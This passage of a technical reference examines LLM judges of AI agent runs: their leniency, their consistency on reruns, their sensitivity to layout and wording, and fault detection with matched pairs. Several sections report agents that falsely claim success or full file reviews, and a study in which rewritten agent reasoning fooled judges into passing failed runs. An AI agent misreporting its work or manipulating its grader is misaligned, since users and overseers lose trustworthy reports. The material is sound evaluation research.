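Requiring both models to pass a run gives almost the same result as using GPT-5-mini alone, and accepting a pass from either gives almost the same result as using Qwen alone. Having a person review every disagreement would be more useful. The two sets together contain 104 different runs, and only one model is wrong on 82 of them. The reviewer could correct those 82 but would miss the 22 that both models get wrong. The real gain would be smaller, because even when a run is missing from one model's set, up to three of the five methods may still have misjudged it with that model.

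Voting among methods that use the same model doesn't remove the model's leniency either. With Qwen, passing a run only when five of the six methods approved it gave 87.1% precision and 87.8% recall. GPT-5-mini did better on both measures with only three votes required.

GPT-5-mini's strictness as a judge depended on the method. Its published precision and recall imply that it marked more than a third of the successful runs as failures with A3's two modes, but only 5% with the plain judge. Qwen was more lenient than GPT-5-mini with all six methods, passing 8 to 25 percentage points more of the failed runs. This is another reason to test the exact pair of model and method, and to measure both error rates.

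Lowering the cut-off can make a strict judge more lenient, as Subramanian's web results suggested, but only if the judge's probabilities are informative. Wang and colleagues' plain judge reported high confidence in at least 95% of its verdicts with every model, so moving the cut-off would change few of them.

Two judges can have the same accuracy but make different errors. *MobileGym* (2026), which presents a simulator for training phone agents, had people check a judge's verdicts on 118 runs on real phones, half by an agent before training and half by the same agent after it. The judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, made 12 errors, 8 of them false passes, and GPT-5.4 also made 12 on the same recordings. Qwen3.6-Plus made 5 of its errors on the untrained agent and 7 on the trained one, while GPT-5.4 made 3 and 9. With so few errors, the difference could be chance, but a pattern like GPT-5.4's can distort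 a before-and-after comparison even when overall accuracy looks fine.

### Agents that report success after failing

Many failed runs end with a confident report of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, by agents from eight model families. Of these, 1,730 had failed the benchmark's checks. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as admitted failure.

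| Type of task | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

A person who read 200 of these runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. However, the method detects confident wording, whether or not the statements are false. For example, an agent that truthfully reports a refund but overlooks the customer's second request would count as claiming success.

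The rate ranged from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the runs Advani inspected, it used that reasoning to argue that the action must have worked, without checking. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the device's state, which may discourage false claims. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one domain with 15 cases.

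On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent had claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani included only the two agent designs that ever reported failure.

Newer agents also overclaim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files for faults. A program then checked which files each agent had opened, generously counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results.

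In 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 213. It admitted the gap in only 152, about one in five. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had warned their users. Smyth and colleagues tested only five tasks and designed them to be demanding, so these rates may not hold for agent work in general. They also cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of episodes of misaligned behaviour.

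### How well judges catch false claims

Advani gave 295 of the τ²-bench runs to five judge models, all from 2024 or 2025, using five different prompts. The main test was to distinguish failed runs that ended in a claim of success from runs that had succeeded. AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result when the agent's last message was removed. Adding the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions, did not improve its score further (0.63). Most of these judges could see the tool calls and their results, so missing evidence is unlikely to fully explain the low scores.

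The judges in Subramanian's web test had AUROCs of about 0.9, but most of them were newer than Advani's judges, and the test covered every kind of failed run. Advani's test kept only the failures that sounded like successes. A judge can therefore do well overall and still do poorly on the failures that a user is least likely to notice.

Advani argues that judges take confident wording as evidence of completion. Judges rated failed runs as more complete when they ended confidently than when the agent admitted defeat. This is weak evidence, because an admission of failure is a good reason to give a low rating. Removing the last message tests the claim more directly, and it raised AUROC for four of the five models, by at most 0.08. The comparison used about 200 runs, so changes of that size could be noise.

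Advani also reports that judges scored an AUROC of no more than 0.54 on AppWorld, but that result doesn't measure how well they detect failure, because all 200 runs in the test set had failed. The agent claimed success in 100 of them and admitted failure in the other 100. A perfect judge would have marked all 200 tasks incomplete, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did much better than the AI judges on τ²-bench. When Advani flagged the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%. The two were tested on different sets of runs, and the published figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's set and 45% of the judge's. Adjusting for this raises the judge's figure only to about 16%, so the difference in sets explains little of the gap.

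However, the classifier's figures overstate its advantage on new tasks. They imply an AUROC above 0.9, which it reached only when the test tasks had also appeared in its training data. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.83, and it fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were real successes. A team with labelled runs from its own product could use such a classifier to decide which runs a person should check, but not to fail runs automatically.

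### Using the agent's account without relying on it

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, made judges pass more failed runs. Deleting the reasoning would prevent this manipulation, but it also removes information that judges use. When the researchers removed the unaltered reasoning from web transcripts, judges recognised fewer real successes, and recall fell by up to 13 points. A click on a numbered page element is hard to interpret without the agent's note about what it was trying to do.

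Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning has a similar drawback. Strong warnings reduced the number of flipped verdicts, but recall fell by 10 to 20 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make a judge stricter and do little to help it tell real progress from claimed progress. Cui and colleagues' desktop tests suggested that how much the agent's words help the judge may also depend on how capable the agent is.

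A better approach is to keep the agent's account but give it less weight than other evidence. The Universal Verifier by Rosset and colleagues reads the agent's claims, but a conflicting screenshot overrides them. This works only if the screenshot is reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent and its judge can agree on a wrong answer because both relied on the same outdated source. Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve this. A judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use, and its developers should measure how often it accepts the agent's actual errors.

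A judge can check some claims without searching the transcript. In the file-review study, a program listed the files the agent had and had not opened. Smyth and colleagues gave the judge this list and the agent's report, but not the transcript, and the judge decided whether the report was consistent with the list. The agent's reasoning during the run therefore could not influence the verdict. The method suits claims about actions that leave a record, such as opening a file or sending a payment. It can't establish whether the agent understood what it read. Even when the agent's tool results contained every line needed to spot a planted fault, the agent failed to report the fault about 17% of the time.

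## How reruns, layout, wording and length change verdicts

A judge can also give different verdicts when it grades the same run more than once. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a pass is only slightly more likely than a fail, the judge will therefore sometimes return a fail. Researchers need to know how often verdicts change on reruns before they can measure the effect of layout or wording.

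### The same input twice

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, it chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table shows each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two ratings per item.

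| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3 gave the same answer in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. On each of the other 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs picked at random disagree on at least 26% of all conversations. When two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, even with three possible answers, so at least 13% of Qwen3's verdicts must be wrong. About 28% were wrong when measured against the majority of human raters.

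Newer models give steadier verdicts when rerun. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models released in 2025 and 2026 on short texts that were, for example, possibly toxic or AI-written. Each model judged the same input ten times at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, or at its default setting if it did not accept a temperature. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 1.1% (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 11.7% (Grok-4.1 Reasoning) and averaged about 5%. Most of the texts were deliberately borderline, so the rates on ordinary material should be lower.

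Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical verdicts on agent conversations either. In *Evaluating AI Agents*, Microsoft blogger kaiqi (2026) had five GPT-4-family models grade one exchange 100 times each on how well the agent had met the user's request. GPT-4.1 gave it a 3 out of 5 in 40 runs and a 4 in the other 60, while GPT-4o gave it every grade from 3 to 5. In the tool's sample output, a 3 is enough to pass, and no model graded the exchange below 3, so all 500 grades were passes at that threshold. At a threshold of 4, GPT-4.1 would have failed the exchange in 40 of its 100 runs.

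Such variation may barely affect an agent's overall score. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, ran its judge three times over the same transcripts from two agents. Each agent's success rate varied by less than two points. The standard deviations, 0.95 and 0.79 points, were similar to those from rerunning agents on the tasks. However, individual verdicts may still have changed, because a pass that becomes a fail cancels out a fail that becomes a pass.

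Updating the software that runs a model can change far more verdicts than a simple rerun. Mohammadi ran a small open model on the 400 support-desk transcripts in August 2026 and again in October, using a newer version of the program that serves the model. The model, the prompt and the temperature of 0 stayed the same. The judge that checked every step repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts. A second judge, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, repeated 289, or 72%. Most of the faults in this set don't show in the reply, so the second judge was largely guessing, and tiny numerical differences were probably enough to change its verdicts. A team that reaches its judge through a company's servers may never learn of such an update.

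### Voting, and switching the randomness off

Haldar and Hockenmaier tried two remedies on the summaries. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. Switching off random sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which they present as a trade-off for consistency. But for each model that loss was no larger than the ordinary spread between its runs, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak. However, users can't spot a consistent judge's close calls by rerunning it, because they see the same answer every time.

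Voting can only remove errors that vary from run to run. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) estimated how strongly a judge's errors are correlated across repeated votes, where 0 means the votes err independently and 1 means they always err together. For Qwen3 models, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to fool judges. Five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%. MiniMax's models had lower correlations, around 0.7, which still left little to gain from voting.

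Using three votes instead of one also brought no measurable gain in accuracy for Mohammadi's step-checking judge on agent transcripts, and it took three times as long. With three votes, the judge missed 42 of the 50 replies that contained an invented promise, and all three votes were wrong on 32 of those 42.

### A different judge model

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing a judge with a larger or newer model. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on one dataset of single answers and three of paired answers. On the paired datasets, they tested each step up to the next size or release, 18 steps in all. Only Qwen3's move from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a statistically reliable gain, and only on two of the three datasets. No MiniMax step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored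 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. A different model came first on each paired dataset, so a judge's rank on one kind of material is a poor guide to its rank on another.

Two judges that are each right 85% of the time disagree on 30% of runs if they never make the same mistake. In kaiqi's study of 600 synthetic conversations with an agent, pairs of judge models agreed on pass or fail 75.6% of the time. A rewritten prompt for the same criterion raised that to 88.9%, close to the 89–93% agreement among people. The rewrite also made the judges much stricter. Their precision against human verdicts rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, while recall fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. Success rates measured before and after the rewrite would not be comparable, even though kaiqi reports that overall agreement with people improved.

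Changing the judge model affects verdicts less when the question is narrow. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in several languages, uses a judge for only two of its seven checks, those on emails and notes. Three judge models agreed with one another on 94.1% of items, and all three produced the same ranking of agents as the human labels.

The opposite happened when judges had to find the mistake in long agent runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges mark the step where a run went wrong or answer that it contained no mistake. The runs averaged 61 steps and included ten successes as decoys. The GPT-6 judges marked a mistake in eight of the ten successes and cleared only one of the 47 failed runs. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's older o3 were more lenient, clearing as many as 11 of the failed runs. One human annotator marked a mistake in none of the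 successes, and another did so in one. With only ten successes, the 95% interval for the GPT-6 judges' rate runs from 49% to 94%, but even the lower end is far above the annotators' rates. Wang and colleagues saw a milder shift towards strictness when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as the judge of phone runs.

A team that upgrades its judge can keep its results comparable by saving old transcripts and regrading them with the new judge. Otherwise an agent may seem to have got worse when only the judge has changed.

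### How RAND's harness tests a judge

The changes so far concern the judge. Dev and colleagues built RAND's Judge Reliability Harness to alter the material as well. Two of their datasets, HarmBench and FORTRESS, test whether a chatbot's response to a dangerous request is harmful. Neither contains agent transcripts. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers pick about ten items from a dataset, covering its main categories, each with a response and a correct label. (The HarmBench scores come in fifteenths, so those tests probably had 15 items.)
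2. GPT-4o mini writes altered versions of each response. Gemini 3 Pro checks that they have the intended label, and a person accepts, edits or rejects them.
3. Four judges grade every version: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.
4. The harness calculates the share of verdicts that match the target label.

Three of the tests change only the layout. One adds or removes blank lines between paragraphs, another puts clusters of extra spaces inside lines, and the third indents lines. Other tests reword the response, lengthen it, shorten it, or rewrite it so that the correct verdict flips. In the rerun test, the judge grades exact copies of the response. The table gives the mean score of the four judges.

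| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the same response | 68% | 83% |
| Layout, three tests | 62%, 55%, 50% | 73%, 83%, 80% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | not reported | 73% |
| Label flip | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout lower reliability more than changes in meaning do. They also say that slips such as typos are more likely to disrupt judges than changes in content are, although no test in the harness contains typos.

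### Whether layout really hurts more than meaning

The fair measure of a judge's sensitivity to layout is the gap between its layout score and its rerun score. A low layout score alone does not show that layout changed any verdicts. For example, a judge that gets four of ten original responses wrong and ignores layout completely will repeat the same four errors after someone adds blank lines, so it will score 60% on both the layout test and the rerun.

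Of the three datasets, only HarmBench supports the harness's conclusion. Its three layout scores are 7, 13 and 18 points below reruns, while its paraphrase score is 4 points above. On FORTRESS, changes of wording and meaning lowered scores more than layout did. Paraphrase is 26 points below reruns and label flips are 33 below, while two of the three layout scores are within about 3 points of reruns and the third is 11 below. The third dataset, of student essays graded from 1 to 6, is inconclusive, since its worst layout test scored 35% and its reruns 38%.

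The tests also use only ten items, so one changed verdict moves a judge's score by 10 points. Averaging four judges over the same ten items doesn't make those items more representative. The rerun baseline is also unreliable, since the four judges' rerun scores on HarmBench range from 38% to 85%.

Some low scores may come from the altered responses themselves. A paraphrase can blur the detail that made a response dangerous, and a judge that then changes its verdict has not made a mistake. The human reviewers saw no need to edit any of the altered responses in these two datasets, but when Gemini 3 Pro refused to check a dangerous text, GPT-4o mini checked and approved its own alteration.

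A better measure would compare how often the verdict changes between the original and the altered version with how often it changes between two identical copies of the original. *Jagged Judges* includes a comparison of this kind. Besides the plain reruns, the nine models judged each text with a string of 64 random characters in the prompt and an instruction to ignore it. On average, 4.9% of verdicts changed in the plain reruns and 6.8% changed with the string. Most of the variation would have happened without the string, so reporting only the 6.8% would have greatly overstated its effect. The string made almost no difference to Grok-4.1 Reasoning (11.7% and 11.8%), but the share for Claude 4.6 Sonnet rose from 2.1% to 5.7%.

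### Longer and shorter versions

The harness does not consistently score longer responses higher. Longer versions scored 9 points above reruns on HarmBench but 18 points below them on FORTRESS. Shorter versions also scored below reruns on FORTRESS, by 11 points.

Tests in which the judge picks the better of two answers show a clearer effect, at least for weak judges. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers in LLMBar, the measured bias was 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Order can't affect a judge that grades one transcript at a time, but it can affect a judge that picks the best of several attempts.

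*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lengthened answers by repeating their own sentences, so the longer answer was always the worse one. A small Qwen2.5 model preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of the English comparisons and 25% of the Hindi ones. Each figure comes from only ten original answers, so the difference between the languages may be due to chance.

### Edited agent transcripts

The harness also has two tests for agents. One introduces a violation of the grading rules into a transcript, and the other edits the transcript until it meets those rules. Dev and colleagues applied each test to 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of how agents respond to harmful multi-step requests. A planning model reads the transcript and lists the messages to change. A second model rewrites them one by one while a third keeps a summary, so that later messages fit the earlier edits. A fourth model can check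 whether the finished transcript deserves the new verdict.

People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts in which violations were added automatically, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with writing them. In the other test, they had to correct only two of 16. The researchers also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 for this benchmark because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned.

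The table shows how many transcripts each judge graded correctly. The 95% intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method, show how uncertain such small counts are.

| Judge | Violation introduced | 95% interval | Violation removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 72–99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 72–99% |
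| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 12 of 16 (75%) | 51–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 44–86% | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 72–99% |

Chance could explain why Opus looks clearly worse than the other judges at spotting violations. All the judges graded the same 16 transcripts, and Opus was wrong on only three more than the others. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the other judge caught three violations that Opus missed and missed none that Opus caught. Even then, two equally good judges would produce a split that lopsided one time in four. The same holds for Gemini's 12 against 15 in the other test.

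Dev and colleagues also point out that Opus did much better on the cleaned-up transcripts than on those with violations. If it were equally good at both, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. A study would need roughly 70 transcripts for each judge to have a good chance of confirming a real difference between 69% and 87.5%.

These two tests measure whether judges give the right verdict after the content has changed, so they provide no evidence about layout, wording or length. The single-response results can't show how those factors affect verdicts on agent transcripts, which are much longer than a chatbot's response and mix the agent's prose with commands, error messages and page text. Extra spaces might matter less in a transcript because they are a smaller share of the text, or more because indentation helps a reader tell one step from the next.

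### Condensed logs and deleted reasoning

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test on agent transcripts in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents...*. They altered the text of 800 transcripts from a security benchmark but left the recorded tool calls and their effects unchanged. In one version, a language model condensed the log but kept the main actions. In another, the researchers deleted the agent's reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then decided whether the agent had completed its task, both as a plain judge and as an agentic judge with access to the restored environment.

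| Version of the transcript | Plain judge: verdicts changed | Plain judge: runs passed | Agentic judge: verdicts changed | Agentic judge: runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 42.4% | | 54.6% |
| Condensed log | 21.5% | 41.4% | 17.9% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning deleted | 16.6% | 42.2% | 13.6% | 56.2% |

Condensing the log changed more than a fifth of the plain judge's verdicts but moved the overall pass rate by only one point. The published figures imply that 90 passes became fails and 82 fails became passes, so a team tracking only the pass rate would have barely noticed the change. The problem persisted with the agentic judge, even though it had access to the environment and could have checked the facts there without relying on the log.

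Fu and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts to the alterations, but they do not report how often verdicts change when the judge is rerun on an unaltered transcript. One sign that ordinary rerun variation explains a good part of the result is that very different alterations had similar effects. Adding a line in which the agent claims success or admits failure changed 14% to 18% of verdicts, about as many as deleting all of the agent's reasoning did.

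The second sign is that the verdict changes were concentrated in the same transcripts. If the four alterations had affected the plain judge independently, about 55% of the transcripts would have received a different verdict under at least one of them, but only 38.5% did. Many of these runs were probably close calls that the judge could have decided differently on a second reading.

Condensing the log can also remove the detail that decides whether the task was done, so a changed verdict might be reasonable given what the judge could still see. These runs also contained planted attacks, which may have made them harder to judge than ordinary runs.

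KC's software could better isolate the effect of format. It can write a log as a compact list of tool calls and results or as a full record that includes the agent's thoughts, and it can pad a run with repeated steps. KC describes these options but reports results only for ordinary text.

Judges often have to work with cut transcripts as well. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which presents a method for finding the faulty step in an agent's run, gives its model at most 8,192 tokens of log and drops the oldest steps when the log is longer. In a long version of the kettle run, this rule could remove the step where the agent sorted the list by price. The judge would then see a kettle in the cart but no evidence that it was the cheapest. Wang and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on phone runs when they had fewer screenshots, but those tests don't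 show what happens when a text log loses its beginning.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to change only the layout or log format of agent transcripts and compare the result with plain reruns. The experiment would be simple to run. It needs several hundred transcripts with trusted labels, about half of them successes, and several versions of each:

- the same log with different blank lines, spacing and indentation
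- the same steps written as a numbered list, a table or structured data
- the same log with a few harmless extra steps, such as reading a page again
- the same material with the task instruction after the log instead of before it
- the same log without its oldest steps

Only steps that read something without changing it can serve as padding, because an agent that clicks "Place order" twice may order two kettles. Shuffling the steps can also change the outcome, since placing an order and then cancelling it is different from cancelling an old order and then placing a new one. At most, a researcher could swap two neighbouring steps that only read information and do not depend on each other.

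Cutting the log removes evidence, so its effect on verdicts should be analyzed separately. An annotator should mark whether the removed steps contained anything needed for the verdict. If they did, a changed verdict may be correct given the remaining log.

The judge should then read every version at least twice, including the original. Suppose it passes a certain transcript with probability p in the original version and q in the altered one. Let D be the probability that two readings disagree. Then

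D(original, altered) − ½ × [D(original, original) + D(altered, altered)] = (p − q)²

The left side can be estimated from the repeated readings and averaged over all transcripts. It is zero when the alteration makes no difference, however noisy the judge is. The judge needs to reread both versions, not just the original. Suppose it passes the original half the time and the altered version every time. Its readings then disagree 50% of the time within the original and 50% of the time between the two versions. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give zero and hide a large effect, while the formula gives 0.25.

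The study should also report how many false passes and false fails each version produces, because a format could make the judge stricter or more lenient without changing its accuracy.

The number of transcripts a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a judge's verdicts differ between two readings of the original on 5% of transcripts, and a new layout raises that to 15%. With one comparison of each kind per transcript, about 140 transcripts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new layout raises the rate only to 8%, the study needs more than 1,000. AgentRewardBench, with 1,302 transcripts labelled by experts, is large enough for either.

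## Testing whether a judge detects faults

To test whether a judge detects faults, a researcher has to show it the same runs with and without the faults. A judge that fails every transcript gives perfectly stable verdicts and catches every fault, but it is useless because it would fail the same runs if nothing were wrong with them.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a clean run and a copy of it with one fault added. The judge grades the two transcripts separately and doesn't know that they belong together. Paired discrimination is then

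share of faulty copies failed − share of clean originals failed

A judge scores 1 if it is perfect, about 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the faults, and below 0 if it marks clean runs as failed more often than faulty ones.

Suppose someone takes ten correct shopping runs and removes one necessary step from a copy of each. Three invented judges grade all 20 transcripts.

| Judge | Faulty copies failed | Clean originals failed | Paired discrimination |
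|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +0.2 |
| Careful | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +0.6 |

Ranking these judges by the share of faults they catch puts them in exactly the wrong order. Across ten pairs, the suspicious judge failed both transcripts in five, only the faulty one in three, only the clean one in one, and neither in one. Pairs with the same verdict on both transcripts don't affect the difference between the shares of faulty and clean transcripts it failed, which is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2.

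Some judges in real use report faults in most of the cases they check. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing whether agents follow company policy, compared a judge with two human annotators on 207 policy checks. The published counts imply that the annotators found 42 violations and that the judge caught 38 of them, or 90%. But the judge reported a violation in 121 of the 165 cases where the annotators saw none, or 73%. These cases were not matched pairs, but the 17-point difference between the two rates is a better measure of the judge's ability to tell violations from compliance than the 90% alone.

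A researcher can also make a pair by changing the question and keeping the answer the same. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges that check whether an answer cites a document still in force. An answer that cites a replaced internet standard is wrong if the question gives a date after the replacement, but right if the date is earlier. In a pilot, this control showed that one model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date in the question.

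### A refund without the eligibility check

Mohammadi used matched pairs on the simulated support desk. The 400 transcripts consist of 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The table compares two judges that both run on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. One receives only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other receives the whole transcript, with instructions to check each step.

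| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: caught | Paired | Step-checking judge: caught | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the eligibility check allowed | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
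| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

In a clean refund, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund and replies. To create the third fault, the program deletes the eligibility check. The refund tool still works because, like a real payment system, it doesn't require the check. The reply is identical, and if the customer was eligible for a full refund anyway, the amount is also correct.

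The reply-only judge therefore gets identical text for the clean run and the faulty one. On all 151 such pairs in the original test, it gave both transcripts the same verdict, confidence and written reasons. It still failed 74% of the runs with skipped checks, but for reasons unrelated to the skipped check. Skipped checks occur only in full-price refunds and refunds with a restocking fee, and the judge also failed 13 of 17 clean runs of the first kind and 10 of 17 of the second.

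The reply-only judge was much less likely to fail a run when the order had not already been refunded. It failed 10 of the 16 clean runs with an earlier refund, but none of the other 50, in which the agent correctly escalated the case. It caught only 34% of the first two faults in the table because they occur in every scenario, including those without an earlier refund.

The judge's apparent ability to detect skipped checks disappears only when each faulty run is compared with its own original. The judge marked 33% of all clean runs as failures, and subtracting that overall rate from its rate for runs with skipped checks would still leave a difference of 41 points.

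Separating faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only judge caught 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome for the customer and 45% of those that did not, but the paired figures are only +0.39 and +0.05, and both come entirely from the two fault types that change the reply.

The share of faults caught can also change while the judge's ability stays the same. In Mohammadi's rerun of the same transcripts on newer software, the reply-only judge caught 20% to 26% of the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. For one type, the share fell by 54 points. Paired discrimination was zero in both runs, which means the judge could not detect these faults in either. Someone who tracked only the share caught would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting them.

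### What 100 clean runs can prove

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and failed none of the 100 clean runs. It also named the faulty step for every fault it caught except early stops, where the fault is a step the agent never took. It got the type of fault wrong for 74 of the 257 faults it caught.

The judge's instructions made the test easier because they list the desk's rules and the six types of fault. Some of their examples match the inserted faults almost exactly, such as an agent looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The perfect score therefore shows that the judge can find faults in a short transcript when it has been told what to look for.

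A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed 397 of the 400 transcripts with the same instructions, including all 100 clean ones. It caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was about −0.01. Its F1 for finding faults was 0.85, about what a judge would get by failing every transcript, since three quarters of them are faulty. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty transcripts it failed, so it could often locate a fault even though it couldn't tell faulty transcripts from clean ones. Only one prompt was tested, so it is unclear whether the model or the prompt caused these results.

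A judge that fails none of 100 clean runs can still have a false-fail rate above zero. If the true rate were 3.6%, the judge would have about a 2.5% chance of passing all 100, so 3.6% is the upper limit of the 95% interval.

This uncertainty matters a lot when faults are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The step-checking judge caught 86% of all the inserted faults, so it would fail about 43 of the 50. With no false fails, every run it failed would be faulty. At a false-fail rate of 3.6%, it would also fail about 34 of the 950 clean runs, and only about 55% of the runs it failed would be faulty. Mohammadi calls this share precision and gives it as 0.55. (Elsewhere in this reference, precision refers to the runs a judge passes.)

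To be confident that at least 90% of the runs the judge fails are faulty, a team would need to test it on about 740 clean runs with no false fails. This assumes the same 5% fault rate and that the judge still catches 86% of faults. Clean runs are easy to produce in a simulation, so a team has little reason to stop at 100.

The best judge in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* had a paired discrimination of 0.81, but it failed some runs that had no fault. If 5% of all runs were faulty, 63% of the runs it failed would be faulty. That share would fall to 25% if 1% of all runs were faulty.

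### What the judge sees and what it is told

The step-checking judge has more evidence than the reply-only judge and different instructions. To separate the effects of evidence and instructions, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of the two, after publishing predictions for the results. The test used 141 clean runs and included the clean original of every faulty run.

| The judge sees | Its instructions | Clean runs failed | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed |
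|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

When a fault left the agent's reply unchanged, no instruction helped a judge detect it unless the judge could see the agent's steps. When the judge could see the steps, instructions raised paired discrimination from 0.69 to 1.00.

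The instructions improved detection of only two kinds of fault. Even when told to judge only the reply, the judge that saw every step marked all 100 runs with a skipped eligibility check or an excessive refund as failures. But it caught only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. Neither of those faults affects the customer's outcome, so they are not much reason to fail a run when judging only the reply.

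For faults that change the reply, letting the judge see the agent's steps made no measurable difference. When the judge had the step-checking instructions, seeing the steps changed paired discrimination by +0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.16).

The clinical study tested the value of evidence on a larger scale. It started from 193 correct runs on a simulated medical records system, 137 by real agents and the rest scripted. It then made 416 faulty copies with eight types of error, which included acting on the wrong patient and ordering ten times or a tenth of the right dose. The table shows the average results of six open models, all told to check each step.

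| The judge sees | Clean runs failed | Paired, answer unchanged | Paired, answer changed |
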